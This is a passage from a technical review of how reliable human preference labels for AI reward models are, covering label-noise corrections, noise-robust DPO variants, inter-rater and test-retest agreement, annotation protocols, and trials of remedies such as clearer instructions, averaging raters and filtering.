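This is a better test than Wu's because the judge, though still a language model, was not trained on the labels under study. With the ordinary loss, flipping an added 20% of the labels lowered performance by two to eight points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 10 to 20. The drop steepens, as expected if the information in a label falls with (1 − 2e)². In the worst case, GPT-5 preferred the default response to the one the reward model had chosen from 20 candidates.

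The corrected loss did better than the ordinary loss in all 12 comparisons, but its advantage when 20% of labels were flipped ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 points. The researchers also tuned a setting in the corrected loss that, at zero, turns it back into the ordinary loss. If they tuned it on the same win rates they report, the corrected loss could hardly have done worse than the ordinary one.

### Checking the assumed flip rate with a retest

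Wang and colleagues treat *a* as a number to tune because nobody can observe the flip rate directly. They prove that setting *a* too high does no harm. The proof relies on the paper's earlier assumption that every true preference is certain, which means that all disagreement comes from flips.

If raters waver between two responses, assuming too high a flip rate inflates the learned margin, because the corrected loss can't distinguish a flipped label from a close call. Suppose no labels are flipped and raters pick response A 73% of the time, so the true margin is 1. A loss that assumes 20% of labels are flipped would attribute most of the minority choices to error and learn a margin of 2.04. With an assumed rate of 30%, the margin would grow without limit.

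A retest can put an upper limit on the flip rate. If flips are independent and occur at rate e, test-retest agreement can't exceed (1 − e)² + e² on average, and it reaches that level only if raters' underlying preferences stay the same. An assumed flip rate of 40% therefore implies agreement of at most 52%, while the 68% agreement in the chatbot-memory study implies a flip rate of at most 20%. Because the study's sample was small, that limit could be anywhere from about 11% to 36%. If raters remembered their first answers, the calculated limit would be too low.

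Repeating pairs in which one response is plainly better would narrow the estimate of the flip rate further, because raters should judge those pairs consistently. If agreement on them were 90%, the flip rate would be about 5%. In the translation contests, the hidden human translation won or tied 96% of its comparisons, which is weak evidence that outright reversals can be rare.

Other estimates of label noise don't answer this question. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 3.6% of those in HelpSteer as suspicious. Such software looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It will also flag honest choices between nearly equal responses and choices that reflect unusual tastes, and it will miss errors that the model has learned to reproduce.

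### When robust methods make things worse

The corrected loss assumes that most labels on any pair are right. In the skimming example, only 44% of the labels favoured the useful but shorter response, and the ordinary loss gave it a margin of −0.25. Correcting for a 20% flip rate changes the margin to −0.41, which makes the error larger even though 20% is the true overall rate.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) show the danger of label errors in an experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on comparison labels without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward depends on how much training has changed the probability of each response. They flipped labels in HH-RLHF either at random or by length, to favour shorter responses. They then compared ordinary DPO with Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, and with their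 own method, GAPO.

| Added flips | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% at random | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| 20% at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 30% at random | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| 40% at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 10% by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% by length | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
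| 40% by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO ranked more test pairs correctly than the ordinary method at every rate of random label flips. When the flips depended on length, its accuracy was ten percentage points higher than the ordinary method's with 10% of labels flipped, but five points lower at 20% and seven points lower at 40%, where it did worse than guessing.

A plausible reason is that noise-robust methods discount labels that don't fit the general pattern. Suppose raters originally chose the longer response in half of the pairs, and all the flips fall on those pairs. If 20% of all labels are flipped, the shorter response wins in 70% of pairs, and if 40% are flipped, it wins in 90%. The general pattern then favors shorter responses, so a robust method starts to discount the correct labels that favor longer ones.

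During training, GAPO nudges the model's parameters in a harmful direction and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall the most. In a run with 20% random flips, 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so most of the labels in that fifth were correct. Under 40% length-dependent flips, GAPO did no better than ordinary DPO. DPO's results are erratic (51.7% at 10% flips and 54.3% at 20%), so differences of two or three points in these results may mean little.

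Pan and colleagues compared many more remedies under errors that varied with the content, but their data were ratings of single responses, reduced to two categories, rather than comparisons. A correction that assumes a fixed error rate for each category helped only slightly. On HelpSteer it reduced the prediction error from 0.083 to 0.080, while their own method reduced it to 0.063. Across three datasets, the fixed-rate correction achieved 15% to 23% of their method's improvement.

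Pan and colleagues' method leaves out a chosen share of the labels, mainly those that disagree with the labels on similar texts. It worked best when that share roughly matched the true flip rate, so the developer needs an estimate of that rate for this remedy too. They acknowledge that it also fails when the errors form a consistent pattern. If raters favour the longer response on a whole class of prompts, the labels on similar texts will all contain the same mistake.

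## What annotation protocols for AI feedback measure and report

Published work seldom reports how often the raters behind a preference dataset would repeat their choices. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, an archive of research on language technology, for papers that report same-rater agreement on any kind of label. They found 56 among more than 80,000 papers, and over half of the 56 were about machine translation.

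The resulting share, less than 0.07%, overstates the neglect because many of the 80,000 papers did not need such a check. The search also covered only one archive, and companies published several of the best-known preference datasets elsewhere.

Fifteen of the 56 papers don't report enough to determine the retest interval. In most of the others, raters saw the repeated items within the same session, when they may still have remembered their first answer. The longer intervals ranged from a few minutes to a year. Authors who explained why they collected repeats usually mentioned quality control, and none raised the possibility that a changed answer might itself be informative. Researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology, by contrast, often publish same-rater agreement.

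### Twelve protocols compared

The early projects on human feedback reported how often people agreed with each other or with the researchers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the Anthropic data behind HH-RLHF, crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a later collection of over a million comparisons, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another.

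Some newer projects use several raters on fewer items. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) had two people judge each item in a mostly Chinese dataset. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) hired three experts per item to compare responses to prompts that contain images. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *TaP* (2025) used human raters to check labels from language models. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) relabelled 720 of Anthropic's pairs. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of single responses.

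In the table, "not reported" means the paper's account of its labelling doesn't mention the point, though the researchers may have done it. A dash means the table doesn't specify that detail.

| Source | Raters per item | Agreement | Ties | Left out | Order of responses | Same-rater repeats and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Usually 1 | 72% between raters, 77% with researchers | Allowed | Indifferent answers (from the agreement figures); weakest raters | Not reported | Not reported |
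| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Mostly 1 | 72.6% and 77.3% in two groups of raters | Encouraged | Ties; applicants who did poorly in screening | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 1 | About 63% with researchers | None in the data | Weakest preferences | – | Not reported |
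| *Llama 2* and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | – | – | "Negligibly better or unsure" (Llama 2) | Two weakest of four preference levels (Llama 3) | – | – |
| PRISM | 1, in their own conversation | Not applicable | – | – | – | Accidental only |
| Quan | 2 | 74% | – | None; raters discussed items to reach consensus | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3, on 200 sampled pairs | 75.4% and 78.0% with GPT-4 | Not allowed | – | – | – |
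| Yasunaga and colleagues | 3 | 75% "non-disagreement" | Allowed | Three-way splits; majority ties | Shuffled in the benchmark | Not reported |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2 | 59% or 81%, depending on ties | Allowed | None in the full results | Not reported | Same pairs in another format; interval not reported |
| *TaP* | – | Almost 80% | Allowed | – | – | – |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues (ratings) | 3 | All three agree on 81%; alpha 0.28 | Not applicable | Raters who repeatedly failed attention checks | Not applicable | Not reported |
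| Broukhim and colleagues | 8 to 10 | ICC of 0.24 (text) and 0.31 (audio) for scores | Allowed | Raters who failed an attention check | Counterbalanced | Not reported |

The table's last column lists no planned retest of an unchanged comparison, so the most direct evidence is still the small three-day retest in the chatbot-memory study. Dsouza and Kovatchev's design is the closest in the table. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computing course, judged the same pairs at different times in two formats. They scored each response from 1 to 5 in one format, and chose between the two responses or declared no preference in the other.

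On 12% of pairs, a rater's scores favoured one response and the same rater's direct choice favoured the other. When two raters compared the responses directly, they made opposite choices on 19% of pairs. Raters contradicted themselves almost two-thirds as often as they contradicted each other, although the change of format probably caused some of the reversals.

The summarization project came close to running a retest. Its raters drew 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters with each other. Most batches also included comparisons of a fixed model's summaries with human-written ones, to check whether raters' overall preference between the two drifted. It stayed roughly constant. That check would reveal a change in the group's standards, but not inconsistency in individual raters' judgments.

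### Why 63% and 77% are not comparable

The most often quoted agreement rates are 63% for Anthropic's data and 73% to 77% for the summaries. Broukhim and colleagues point out that such figures are not directly comparable across studies, but *TaP* presents its agreement of almost 80% as an improvement on the 60% to 75% in earlier work.

Both the 63% and the 77% measure how often raters agreed with the researchers. But the summarization team trained its raters on comparisons it had already judged, kept those who agreed with it often enough, and fired the lowest performers. Anthropic chose its regular crowd workers mainly by the quality of their conversations and let them decide what "helpful" meant. Its 63% also comes from only about 320 comparisons. Anthropic's researchers suspected the sample was poor because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test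 set.

The summarization researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reported uncertainty is four points, so the true rate may not be lower than the 77%.

The difficulty of the pairs can affect agreement even more. In the summarization project, two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared GPT-4's labels with human ones. The labels matched on 78.0% of the team's own harmlessness pairs and 89.1% of those from an older benchmark, where the choice was simply between a refusal and a harmful response.

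Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters choosing the best of several outputs in a sentiment task matched the authors on 44% of items. If there were four outputs, random choices would match 25% of the time, and kappa would be 0.25. With two options that are chosen equally often, a 63% match gives a kappa of 0.26, which is almost the same agreement beyond chance even though the percentages are 19 points apart.

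Selecting raters carefully doesn't guarantee that they will agree more often. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters partly on whether they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group that hadn't gone through this screening agreed 77.3% of the time. If the two groups judged different outputs, that alone could explain the gap.

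Disagreement rates can also overstate error rates. Quan takes agreement of 60% to 75% to mean that at least 25% of the data is noise. But if every pair has a right answer and each rater independently misses it with probability e, two raters disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Under those assumptions, 75% agreement implies an error rate of 15%, and 60% agreement implies 28%. If part of the disagreement is about taste, the error rate is even lower.

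### One set of labels, three percentages

Agreement in the labels that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected depends on how ties are counted. The two raters gave identical answers (A, B or no preference) on 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer. The summarization researchers instead ignored every comparison where either person was indifferent.

The published figures are enough to calculate the result under that convention. Exactly one of the two raters chose "no preference" on 81 − 59 = 22% of pairs. Raters chose it 20% of the time overall, so both must have chosen it on about 9% of pairs. Both picked a side on the remaining 69%. They picked the same side on 50% of all pairs and opposite sides on 19%, so agreement is 50/69, or 72%.

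Papers can therefore report the same labels as 59%, 72% or 81% agreement. Correcting each figure for chance brings them much closer together, at 0.36, 0.45 and 0.40.

Dsouza and Kovatchev then removed the 13% of pairs they called ambiguous, such as those where one rater found A much better and the other found B a little better. Strict agreement rose from 59% to 67%, lenient agreement from 81% to 93%, and kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. They conclude that the filtered data are of high quality.

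Discarding the 13% of pairs on which the raters strongly disagreed was bound to raise the agreement percentages by about this much. The number of agreements stayed the same but was divided by 87% as many pairs, so 59% became 68% (59/87) and 81% became 93% (81/87). The raters judged the remaining pairs no more reliably than before, and two new raters might disagree strongly about a different 13%. Even for the same raters, there was only a 25% overlap between the pairs that were ambiguous as comparisons and those that were ambiguous as ratings.

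Other projects raise agreement before they calculate it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoided overly subjective prompts, such as requests for jokes. Yasunaga and colleagues revised their instructions after pilot rounds, which raised their "non-disagreement" rate from 63% to 75%. How that rate compares with chance depends on what the term means. Three raters choosing at random among three options would score 78% if it means that they didn't give three different answers, or 56% if it means that no two of them picked opposite sides.

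Leaving out close pairs makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but it's harder to justify when the goal is to describe the reliability of training data. As Llama 2 improved, raters marked a much larger share of comparisons "negligibly better or unsure", so the pairs that a filter would discard became more typical of the model's output.

Filtering out labels or raters doesn't necessarily produce a better reward model. In the summarization project, low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still improved accuracy. Leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

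### What outsiders can't check

Researchers can calculate test-retest agreement from a public dataset only if it includes repeated pairs and a code that identifies each rater. The time of each judgment and the position of each response would help separate memory and order effects from real changes. A file that lists only chosen and rejected responses contains none of this information. Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or timing information that their tests require.

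Some datasets let researchers check inter-rater agreement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) started from 64,832 summarization labels, kept the comparisons with more than one rater, and built training sets of 2,000 with different levels of agreement. Agreement between raters can't separate differences of taste from random variation within each person. Relabelling old pairs, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did, doesn't show whether the original raters would have repeated their choices.

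The original task can also be hard to recreate. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued with the response the worker had just chosen. A worker who reopened the saved conversation two weeks later would no longer be waiting for an answer. For InstructGPT, one ranking of nine outputs produced up to 36 comparison labels. Showing workers only two of the nine in a retest would change the task, because the other seven may have influenced the first ranking.

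### Attention checks and gold questions

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that it is human nature for unmonitored raters to save effort by answering at random. Projects commonly guard against this with attention checks, which have an obvious answer, and gold questions, which researchers or more experienced raters have already answered.

Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a choice between a coherent response and a nonsensical one, and excluded the 12 of 106 people who preferred the nonsensical one. Someone clicking at random would pass this check at least half the time. If all 12 were guessing, about as many guessers probably remained among the other 94. A check at the start also can't detect a rater who loses concentration later.

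Passing an attention check shows that a rater was paying attention, but close comparisons demand much more. Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters who pass these checks and judge unambiguous items consistently can still be inconsistent elsewhere.

Gold questions are a stricter test. In the 2019 project, the labelling company Scale mixed them with the real items and kept a running estimate of each rater's performance. Raters could not tell the two kinds of item apart at first, but as training changed the model's outputs, the gold questions became distinguishable from new items. Repeated pairs avoid this problem if they come from the same batch as the other items.

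A gold question measures a rater's agreement with whoever wrote its answer, which is useful when raters are checking facts. But on the job-loss prompt, a rater who always prefers sympathy would have perfect test-retest agreement and still fail a gold question whose author favours practical advice. If the gold questions are all clear cases, a rater who wavers on close pairs could pass every one.

Raters can also score high on gold questions because most of the answers are the same. In data from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, raters matched a more experienced team on an average of 91% of gold ratings. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28. The researchers note that chance-corrected measures such as alpha work poorly when most ratings are the same.

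The other two figures aren't reassuring by themselves, as a simplified example with two labels shows. If three raters each gave the top label 93% of the time without looking at the response, all three would agree 81% of the time, with an alpha of about zero. A rater who always gave the top label would score 93% on gold questions if that label was correct for 93% of them. The real alpha was above zero, so the raters did distinguish between responses, but the 91% figure doesn't measure how well.

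Sensory laboratories check whether trained assessors can tell products apart, agree with the rest of the panel and repeat their own scores on duplicate samples. In AI feedback projects, attention checks are a crude test of whether annotators can tell responses apart, and inter-rater agreement has the same role as in sensory laboratories. These projects have no widely used equivalent of duplicate samples.

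### The cost of asking twice

The main objection to routine retests is that a repeated comparison costs as much as a new one. The InstructGPT team already gave most comparisons to a single rater "for cost reasons". Retests also require the same raters to return, and almost half of those who began the two-week study by Abercrombie and colleagues didn't finish it.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing everything would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. They don't say how small it could be. For example, about 20 crowd workers supplied around 80% of Anthropic's data, and the three datasets Anthropic describes contain about 162,000 comparisons. Fifty repeats from each of those workers would add about 1,000 comparisons, or about 0.6%. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per comparison, the repeats would cost roughly $1,000 to $10,000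 or more.

If agreement were around 70%, those repeats would estimate the group's average to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the workers differed a lot. The margin for each worker would be about 13 points, too wide to decide whom to dismiss.

On a fixed budget, repeated comparisons take the place of new ones, but this should lower the reward model's accuracy only slightly. In the summarization project, doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. If that trend holds, a developer who replaced 5% of the new comparisons with repeats would lose less than a tenth of a point, even if the repeated labels contributed nothing to training.

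A stronger objection to retesting is that a label from a second rater is more useful than a second label from the first rater. A developer who only needs the ceiling on a standard reward model's accuracy can calculate it from inter-rater agreement, without a retest.

Developers can't decide how to respond to a low ceiling from inter-rater agreement alone. If two raters drawn from the same large group agree on 63% of pairs, each rater's test-retest agreement could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. If it is near 63%, collecting more labels per pair or improving the task might help. If it is near 100%, raters have firm but opposing preferences, and the developer has to decide whose to follow or train the model to distinguish between them.

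A single retest at the start of a project would also go out of date. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the responses in each pair became harder to tell apart, so agreement in the first batch would probably overstate agreement in the last. In the summarization project, the shared pool made up 10% to 20% of each rater's questions. Showing one in 20 of those items to the same rater again could keep the measurement current and would add at most 1% to the work.

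## Trials of ways to make comparison labels more reliable

Researchers have tested helping raters judge more consistently, averaging several raters' labels, and discarding labels that look unreliable. They usually measured whether different raters agreed more with each other. None of the main trials had the same raters repeat their comparisons under both the old and new methods, so the effect on test-retest agreement is largely unknown.

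### Clearer instructions

Raters may judge the same comparison differently because they apply a different standard each time, and more exact instructions could prevent that. Yasunaga and colleagues revised their instructions over several pilot rounds. The most useful change was to tell raters to look for major errors and omissions. Before this, some had flagged doubtful details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when it was impossible to tell from the picture. The new instructions also counted a caption like "this is a photo of a person" as inadequate, although it contains no error.

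Three raters marked each response as correct or incorrect. All three agreed on 61% of responses before the changes and 75% after. Agreement between pairs of raters, which includes the one pair that agrees when the raters split two to one, rose from 74% to 83%. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

The team didn't randomly assign raters to the old or new instructions, so practice or easier items may have contributed. The new instructions also narrowed the question. Raters who ignore doubtful details will agree more often, but their labels no longer show whether those details matter to people.

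Small changes in wording can also lower agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study of paraphrased instructions, reports that kappa dropped by 0.07 when ten raters scored answers under differently worded versions of the same task. It cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters had confirmed the versions were equivalent.

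Training raters on worked examples carries a different risk, which is that they may all learn the same wrong rule. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), two raters studied a guide and 90 pairs of policy texts with labels and written reasons, then took a blind test on 30 new pairs. After training, they agreed more with each other, but they agreed poorly with the original reference labels. More than half of the test pairs were boundary cases on which the new rules were stricter than the old ones. The researchers still had to decide whether the rule the raters had learned was the right one.

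### Judging the parts before the whole

A rater who attends to accuracy one day and tone the next can reverse a preference without changing their judgment of either quality. Scoring each quality before choosing a response should make the rater consider the same qualities every time.

Quan randomly divided 200 pairs of responses to writing tasks into two groups. Three raters compared the responses in one group directly. For the other group, they scored how well each response followed the request, then its expressiveness, readability, richness and logic, before giving an overall preference. Scoring the qualities first raised overall agreement between raters.

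This is modest evidence, because if the groups were equal in size and agreement was near 70%, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points. A fixed list may also lead raters to neglect qualities that aren't on it, which would raise agreement without making the labels more valid.

*Consultation Checklists* (2022) applied a similar idea to computer-written medical notes. Raters marked individual items as present or absent, correct or incorrect, and more or less important. They agreed with each other much more than raters in an earlier study did, but the two studies used different data and different numbers of raters.

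*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled trial. Three professional translators judged each translation under three methods: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two.

| Method | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Relative time per translation |
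|---|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

Marking errors side by side gave the highest agreement between raters, but the gain was large only for English-to-German translation. The researchers had deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, which helps explain why all the alphas are low.

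They also measured one kind of consistency within each rater. Two systems often make the same mistake in the same sentence, and a consistent rater should mark it both times. When raters saw one translation at a time, they marked such errors consistently in 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw the two translations side by side, they did so in 68% and 79% of cases. Much of this gain could come from seeing both copies of the error at once.

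However, consistency also rose to 47% and 64% between translations the rater had not seen together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the raters' standards. Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing that a remedy makes individual raters more consistent, but it concerns error marks, and no rater judged the same pair twice under the same method.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

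In best-worst scaling, the rater picks the best and worst of four items. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. The two choices therefore settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C.

In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's word-rating study, the rating scale produced a correlation of 0.95 between random halves of the answers. Best-worst scaling reached the same correlation with only 30% as many judgments. Its advantage was greatest for awkward phrases, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), for which the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings.

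These correlations don't measure test-retest agreement, and the researchers had the same raters repeat items only with the rating scale. The method may also work less well for chatbot responses, because reading four long responses takes far more effort than reading four short phrases. If a rater misreads one response and wrongly picks it as the best, up to three comparison labels will be wrong.

### New interfaces

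*DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that can reduce how much a rater has to remember. It uses a language model to split each response into short claims, links similar claims across the two responses and fades the less relevant ones. In a trial, 160 people each compared five pairs from HH-RLHF in this interface and five in a plain one. Their choices matched the existing labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the plain one (p = 0.029). Each comparison took about 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

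The trial measured neither test-retest agreement nor agreement among its participants. The existing labels are an imperfect standard, since each came from one crowd worker. All 160 people judged the same ten pairs, so the gain might not carry over to other pairs.

Agreement can also fall when the interface changes. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained raters tried a tool that highlights words shared by an article and its summaries. Average kappa between raters fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The task changed at the same time, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many as the raters liked.

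The raters had also used the old interface for six months. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the new one explains part of the fall. All six raters called the highlighting useful, including one who never highlighted a word, so asking raters whether they like a tool is a poor way to evaluate it.

### Reviewing earlier answers

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested whether people's judgments become more consistent with each other after people review them. They asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways. Some reviewed pairs of apartments where their ranking differed from the majority ranking predicted by a model trained on other people's comparisons.

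| Type of review | Estimates changed | Average move towards the group's mean | Average move towards the true price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apartment at a time | 29% | $2,300 | $7,600 |
| Random pairs | 29% | −$7,800 | $400 |
| Pairs ranked differently from the majority | 39% | $26,500 | $33,100 |
| The same, with an explanation of the conflict | 43% | $26,300 | $28,100 |
| One apartment at a time, with a computer's estimate | 67% | $122,200 | $104,900 |

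Simply looking again at single apartments or random pairs did not significantly improve consistency or accuracy. The successful reviews all used outside information, either the majority's view or a computer's estimate. Trials of these reviews measured only consistency between people.

The researchers could check that the reviews moved people towards the truth because apartments have prices, but there is no such check for preferences. If most raters wanted practical advice on the job-loss prompt, a rater who values comfort would repeatedly be asked to reconsider under this kind of review. Agreement would rise if the rater gave in, but the reward model would no longer be trained on that rater's real preference. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recommend such aids only where consistency between people is desirable.

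### Averaging over raters

Averaging reduces errors that are independent between raters. Suppose the variance in one rater's scores consists of real differences between responses, T, and everything else, N. Averaging k raters divides N by k and leaves T unchanged, so the ICC of the average is T / (T + N/k). Psychologists usually write this as the Spearman-Brown formula:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

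The ICC on the right side of the formula is for a single rater. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, it was 0.241 for people who read responses, so the formula gives 9 × 0.241 / (1 + 8 × 0.241) = 0.74 for nine raters.

| Raters | ICC of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.95 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from one rater to nine adds 0.50, while going from 29 to 60 adds only 0.05.

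A published ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether it describes one rater or the average of several. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.72 for the average of three raters, which corresponds to 0.46 for one. The difference is much smaller when individual raters agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine raters had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the ICC of their average was 0.996, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

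Pooled results can be very stable even when individual choices are not. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot responses containing advertisements placed in different ways. The preferences estimated from random halves of the data had reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 in the two conditions. The researchers note that these figures don't set a ceiling on human performance. The figures also don't measure how often one person would repeat a choice.

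Averaging several quick judgments can be a better use of time than collecting one with a more careful method. In the translation trial, marking errors side by side took three times as long as choosing the better translation. If alpha is treated as a single-rater ICC, the average of three quick choices on an English-to-German pair would have a reliability of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for one judgment with marked errors. The error marks might still be worth the extra time for the information they provide about the translations.

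Averaging more raters' judgments does not remove errors that the raters share. The participants in *(De)Noise* tended to underestimate prices at first, and recruiting more of them would have made the average more precise but still too low. Similarly, if raters all favour longer responses or misread "helpful" in the same way, averaging will not correct the bias. Shared errors also raise the ICC, because they are counted as real differences between responses. An order effect also remains after averaging unless the developer counterbalances the positions.

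### Another rater or another answer from the same one

Asking the same rater again averages out momentary noise but not that rater's stable tastes. Asking a new rater averages out both. If T is the variance due to real differences between responses, S the variance due to stable differences in taste and E the momentary noise, then n raters who each judge m times have a reliability of

T / (T + S/n + E/(n × m))

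In the reading experiment, T made up about 24% of the variance. Nobody knows how the other 76% divides between taste and noise, so the table shows three possible splits, each with four judgments per response.

| Source of the other 76% | One rater, four times | Two raters, twice each | Four raters, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All momentary noise | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Half noise, half taste | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
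| All taste | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Under these assumptions, asking a new rater is never worse than asking the same rater again, provided the developer wants the group's average preference and the new rater is as careful as the first. Repeats are more useful for learning one person's preferences, for instance to personalise a chatbot, or when few people have the necessary expertise. Only repeats can show which row of the table applies.

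A third option for training is to spend the money on new pairs. Gooding and colleagues note that in OpenAI's summarization project, taking the majority choice of three raters could raise agreement from 72% to 77%. But the project collected about one label per comparison because it prioritized volume.

### Keeping only strong preferences or agreed labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices after its retest, which left 291 of 821 judgments. This should have raised test-retest agreement on the remaining strict preferences from about 65% to 74%, but it also discarded some useful labels. If a label's value is how far its test-retest agreement exceeds 50%, the "slightly better" choices held about a third of the information in the strict preferences. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 75 repeats.

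Keeping only pairs on which raters agree has a stronger effect. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A and 20% prefer B, and the developer keeps a pair only if three raters are unanimous. All three choose A with probability 0.512 and B with probability 0.008, so only 1.5% of the surviving labels favor B. The margin implied by those labels, which represents the apparent strength of the preference, triples from 1.4 to 4.2.

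It could also remove a lot of data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair. In one, raters preferred opposite responses on about 39% of pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent.

After a disputed pair is removed from the training data, the reward model still scores both responses, but those scores depend only on other pairs. If raters split evenly between practical advice and comfort on the job-loss prompt, keeping their labels pulls the two scores closer together. Without those labels, the model might score the practical response higher because raters preferred practical answers to questions about plumbing.

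Evidence on whether such filtering improves training is mixed. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues collected human comparisons of simulated figures learning to stand, walk and run. Training only on examples with high inter-rater agreement did not meaningfully improve the figures' performance.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that programs that detect offensive language performed better when trained on 900 texts on which annotators fully agreed than when trained on all the data. Adding texts with low agreement to the rest lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.734 to 0.728 in one comparison and from 0.746 to 0.723 in another.

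Neither study trained a reward model on comparisons of text. OpenAI's summarization project did, and its low-confidence labels improved accuracy, which is a reason to keep weak preferences. Removing a label is easier to justify when there is separate evidence that it was a mistake, such as an impossibly fast answer.

### Screening raters with repeated items

Repeated items can identify raters who answer carelessly. In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) asked four mathematicians which of two computer-checked proofs took the less standard route. Their packet of 100 comparisons included 12 pairs shown three times each. Unlike most of the trials above, this one measured test-retest agreement on comparisons. The last column of the table is calculated from Somani's counts.

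| Rater | Pairs with the same answer all three times | Agreement between any two answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 of 12 | 94% |
| B | 11 of 12 | 94% |
| C | 9 of 12 | 83% |
| Excluded rater | 4 of 12 | 56% |
| Someone tossing a coin, on average | 3 of 12 | 50% |

These percentages probably overstate how consistent the mathematicians were on the rest of the packet. Somani hand-picked the 12 pairs as clear contrasts, and kappa among the three retained raters was 0.75 on those pairs but 0.48 on the others. The mathematicians may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, since the packet took only around two hours.

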